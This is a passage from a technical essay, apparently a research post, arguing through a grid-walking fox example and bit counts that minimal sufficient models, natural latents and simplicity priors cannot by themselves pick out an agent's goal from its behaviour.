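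Writing out the 10,000 moves literally takes 2 bits each, or 20,000 bits. Specifying the target in the model part takes 10 bits, because there are 1,024 cells. The data part describes the errors. Identifying which moves were errors takes about 0.286 bits per move, or 2,864 bits, and giving the direction of each of the 500 errors takes another 792. The data part therefore takes about 3,660 bits and the whole description about 3,670, not counting the error rate and the fixed instructions for moving toward a target. The model part specifies the fox's target and the data part lists its errors, as proposed.

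The fox could also have a habit of stepping north at a cell next to a bridge, although its route leads west. If it passes through that cell on 200 trips and steps north every time, describing each step as an error takes log 60, or about 5.9 bits, for a total of about 1,180 bits. The rule "at this cell, go north" takes about 12 bits, 10 for the cell and 2 for the direction. The rule begins to save bits the third time the fox does this. With a slack of 10 bits, every acceptable model includes the rule by the fourth time.

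The habit may have nothing to do with what the fox wants. The fox may have formed it because a dog once lived on the other side of the bridge. But compression depends only on how often a pattern recurs and how many bits it takes to state, so the regular part of behavior (the model part) includes habits, limps and the effects of terrain as well as the goal.

Skill also belongs to the regular part. In the discussion of *Goals and short descriptions*, a commenter imagined a chess program like AlphaZero, with 100 bytes of code to recognize checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code to train the program, and a trained network of a billion bytes. The commenter asked which of these figures was the complexity of the player. The player's Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much more than 50,000 bytes, because rerunning the training reproduces the network and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. This assumes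 that the training uses no random numbers, or generates them from a short seed. Only 100 of those 50,000 bytes specify the goal of winning, and the rest describe a way of becoming good at it.

The minimal sufficient model may not contain the goal. So even a defender who accepts that the model part contains other things cannot assume that the goal is somewhere among them. If it were, the zoologist would at least have a shorter text to search.

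### How an arbitrary goal falls into the data part

The model in the grid example includes the target, but a simpler model is just as good. It specifies only that the fox is heading for some cell and leaves the choice of cell to the data part. The total length stays the same because the 10 bits that specify the target move from the model to the data part. The definition uses the simplest sufficient model, which here is the one that does not include the target.

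The argument holds for goals of any length. It is an inference from the definition of sophistication, not a published theorem. Let g be the agent's goal, written as a string, and let e be the record of its errors and other accidents. Suppose the agent's behavior is x = F(g, e), where F is a simple total function that turns any goal and any errors into behavior. Suppose also that g and e together are incompressible and that a short program can recover both from x.

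1. Since a short program computes g and e from x, K(x) cannot be much smaller than the combined length of g and e.
2. F produces x from the pair (g, e). This gives a two-part description whose model part is F and whose data part has the length of g plus the length of e, with a few more bits to mark where g ends.
3. F is simple, so the total is only slightly more than K(x), and F is a sufficient model once the slack covers the difference.
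4. The sophistication of x is therefore at most K(F), however long g is.

The table applies this to the fox with the habit, leaving out the error rate and the fixed instructions. Random errors now affect only the 9,800 moves made away from the bridge, so describing them takes about 3,583 bits.

| Description | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move written out | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
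| Heads for row 29, column 4; bridge steps count as errors | 10 | 4,765 | 4,775 |
| Heads for row 29, column 4; goes north at the bridge | 22 | 3,583 | 3,605 |
| Heads for some cell; always makes the same move at some other cell | 0 | 3,605 | 3,605 |

The habit loses its details in the same way as the goal. The last model includes the existence of one exception, but the exception's place and direction are in the data part. The model therefore describes only the general form of the behavior, which this fox would share with any other that had a target and a fixed exception.

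Because the target takes only 10 bits to specify, the result could depend on the computer. On some machines, the instruction to read a target from the data may take more bits than specifying the target directly. This difference doesn't matter for a goal that takes many more bits to describe. Suppose a fox has an arbitrary order of preference over all 1,024 cells and always heads for the best one it can reach. There are 1,024! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 8,770 bits. If the record is long enough to reveal the whole order, all those bits can go into the data part, and the model specifies only that the fox has some order of preference. The fox then has about the same sophistication as one whose preferences fit in 10 bits.

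An arbitrary goal plays the same role as the positions of the tendrils in the simulated cup of coffee. Vitányi similarly treats the number of repetitions as accidental, although his astronomy example keeps the parameters in the model. By the argument above, any of those parameters that are arbitrary and take many bits to state could be moved into the data part without lengthening the description.

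If models are sets, the model must still specify the number of errors, just as it must specify the number of ones in the 1,000-bit string. It can leave out the target, because doing so makes the set at most 1,024 times as large and so adds no more than 10 bits to the index. The zoologist therefore learns from the minimal sufficient set how often the fox goes wrong, but not where it was trying to go.

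The argument requires g to be incompressible. If the target is the highest point on the map, a short rule identifies it, and keeping that rule adds little to the model's length. A long goal may also have a regular part that the minimal model would keep, such as an order of preference that follows many separate rules about food and shelter. The model part thus keeps the regularities in a goal and drops the arbitrary details. But goals are often arbitrary in this sense. Someone who wanted to know what a fox was doing would want to know which den it was returning to, even if another den nearby was equally good.

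### Requiring that the target be explained

Effective complexity allows a describer to add a constraint set, and the zoologist could use one to bring the target back into the model. Suppose the zoologist requires the ensemble's average endpoint to be within two rows and two columns of where this fox's trips end. If trips head for random cells, their average endpoint is the middle of the map, near row 16.5 and column 16.5, so the constraint excludes that ensemble and leaves the one with row 29 and column 4 as its target.

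Even so, a model can satisfy the constraint without specifying the exact cell. An ensemble whose members head for random cells in the five-by-five block around the target also satisfies it. Specifying that block takes about 5.4 bits, and the other 4.6 bits needed to specify the target stay in the data part. To get all 10 bits into the model, the zoologist has to narrow the constraint until it allows only one cell.

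The larger problem is that the zoologist chose a constraint on where the trips end. A constraint on which way the fox steps at the bridge would put the habit in the model and leave the target in the data part. Neither constraint is better under the definition. The zoologist must already know that endpoints are the right sort of thing to be a goal, which is much of what the proposal was supposed to reveal.

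Once we have decided what kind of thing the goal is, finding it can be easy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. It then measures how well one can predict a decision by assuming that the decision-maker is optimizing that function. Similarly, the zoologist could test each of the 1,024 cells as a possible target. Whenever the fox makes the move that the true target predicts and a rival target predicts a different one, the rival's description becomes about 5.8 bits longer than the true one. Two such moves add about 11.6 bits, which is more than the 10 bits needed to name a cell. The record therefore contains ample information about the target, but minimizing the model part gives us no reason to look for one.

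Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from behavior and from an agent's internal mechanism, and conclude more generally that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They recommend studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations, following biological work on organisms, instead of relying only on explanations in human terms. *Two Problems for Sophistication* reached a similar conclusion about structure in general. The grid example supports a weaker claim than either. The fox has one target, and anyone who tests the cells will find the same one, but an observer must first decide that the possible goals are cells.

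### Comparing many trips

Another possible remedy is to identify the goal with the information shared by all 400 trips, since the target is the same on each trip but the random errors differ.

Collecting more trips does not change the sophistication of the whole record. One can still describe all the moves with a function that reads the target once from the data part and then reads the errors of every trip. The target takes 10 bits of data whether there are 400 trips or 4 million. A rule that each trip must have its own data part can help.

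This is how natural latents work. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain what they see with different hidden variables. They give conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's. Their version uses probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts the idea to shortest programs. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and says "one of those", and the question is how the bartender knows which other drinks count as the same kind.

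Let x₁, …, xₙ be the records of n trips. A two-part description of them consists of one shared string Λ and a private string φᵢ for each trip, such that a fixed machine produces xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. The shared string Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, each up to a small number of extra bits:

- mediation: Λ and all the private strings together are about as short as any description of this form for the whole collection
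- redundancy: for every single trip, Λ and a private string for that trip are about as short as the shortest description of that trip alone.

Mediation requires Λ to include anything that two or more trips have in common, because otherwise the description would state it more than once. Redundancy excludes anything that does not appear in every trip. Each condition is easy to meet alone. Setting Λ to the complete record of all the trips satisfies mediation if each private string gives the number of its trip. Leaving Λ empty satisfies redundancy, since each private string can then hold a full description of its trip.

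For the fox without the bridge habit, the target passes both tests. The zoologist can read it off the end of any trip, so including it in Λ wastes no bits. If Λ left it out, each of the 400 private strings would have to include it, which would take 4,000 bits in total instead of 10. A model that specifies only "heads for some cell" therefore fails mediation by 3,990 bits. The move that emptied the model part in the previous argument now makes the description longer.

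The main theorem concerns two strings, Λ, which satisfies mediation to within ε bits, and Λ′, which satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits. It states that

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection and O(…) allows a constant factor. If both strings meet both conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other. Two zoologists who each found a natural latent for the same trips would then have found nearly the same information. No such guarantee exists for two minimal sufficient models chosen under different constraints.

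For a single target cell, however, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. The whole record has a K of about 3,670 bits, and the logarithm of that is about 12 bits, which is more than the 10 bits of the target. The two zoologists could therefore disagree completely about where the fox was going without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee becomes informative for goals of hundreds or thousands of bits, such as the order of preference over all the cells. But redundancy then requires every episode to reveal the whole order, and a trip in which the fox chooses between a few cells reveals only a small part of it. The zoologists would need much longer episodes, perhaps a year each, and the fox's preferences would have to stay the same from year to year.

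*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* acknowledges that a natural latent need not exist. If some trips share information that other trips lack, Λ must include it to satisfy mediation but exclude it to satisfy redundancy. The bridge habit is a mild case of this conflict. Leaving it out of Λ would add more than 1,000 bits over the 200 trips that cross the bridge, while including it adds 12 bits for each of the other trips. If the zoologist tolerates 12 extra bits per trip, the natural latent includes both the target and the habit. It includes a limp that affects every trip even without that tolerance. The shared part therefore still includes more than the goal.

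Records from several territories would help narrow it down. If the same fox moved to a new valley, the old bridge would no longer matter. The shared information might then be "go to the den where the cubs are", with the den's position read from the map. This is close to Campolo's idea of a goal as a description that works across environments. But the fox would still have its limp and its skill at finding its way. To separate these from the goal, the zoologist would have to vary them too while keeping the goal the same, which again requires some idea of what the goal is.

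Someone also has to divide the record into episodes. The story of the customer and the bartender assumes that both already see the world as separate drinks, which *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls its most egregious simplification. Trips have natural endpoints if a zoologist already thinks of them as trips, but one who cut the record every hour could separate many moves from the destination that explains them.

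A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* wrote that the idea seems close to sophistication and that the connection might be worth investigating. The reviewer also pointed out that the post gives no rigorous example of a natural latent made of programs, and suggested building one by taking a program for a total function with high complexity, running it on many long random inputs, and using the outputs as the data. The reviewer guessed that the program would then, with high probability, be a natural latent for its outputs.

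The guess also needs the program to leave a trace in every output, just as g had to be recoverable from x in the earlier argument. Consider a function that copies its input, except that it prints a single zero if the input begins with one particular string of 1,000 random bits. This function is total and its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but random inputs will practically never trigger the exception, so the outputs are just unrelated random strings. Including the program in the description of any one of them wastes about 1,000 bits, so it fails redundancy. Similarly, if a fox would abandon its den in a flood but no flood ever comes, this preference leaves no trace in the record, and no method based on the record can find it.

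The reviewer's other reservation is that the formalism is too abstract to reflect what people care about. People's categories depend partly on this, because some features of the world matter more to their decisions than others. The formalism gives 10 bits about the den no more weight than 10 bits about a limp.

### Finding the goal inside the program

Even if the zoologist had a model that contained the goal, they would still need to find the goal in it. This problem came up in the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025), a post about how to identify the same object in different models of the world. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested Kolmogorov's structure function as the right tool. Q Home replied that the structure function concerns programs that generate sets and has nothing to do with the programs' inner workings, where the objects would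 be.

Q Home's example was a long video of dogs. One good model of it might be a physical theory of atoms, in which a dog is a stable cloud of atoms. The structure function gives the length of that model and the size of its set of videos, but it does not help pick out which clouds are dogs. Q Home proposed allowing only programs whose internal structure resembles simple patterns in the sensory data, so that the dogs would be easy to find. Q Home acknowledged that this idea still lacks a precise formulation.

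The objection applies equally to the fox. One program for the set of records that lead to row 29 and column 4 might store the target as a pair of numbers and calculate each move from it. Another might store a table of 1,024 moves and no target. Both list the same set, so they are the same model in Kolmogorov's sense, even though only one contains anything that looks like a goal. The shortest program probably stores the pair of numbers, but nothing marks those numbers as a goal. If the program also contains the cell and direction of the bridge habit, the zoologist sees a few short numbers and has to work out what each one does.

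Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a theorem in 2018 showing that simplicity alone cannot identify an agent's goal from its behavior. They treat an agent's policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that yields the policy. One such pair combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. Another combines a planner that always does the worst it can with a penalty for doing exactly what the agent does.

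On the grid, the zoologist could say that the fox wants to reach the den and moves toward it well, or that it wants to avoid the den and chooses its moves as badly as possible. Both accounts predict the same 10,000 moves with the same errors. Their descriptions differ in length by only the few bits needed to reverse a sign twice, so both would fall within almost any slack large enough to be usable.
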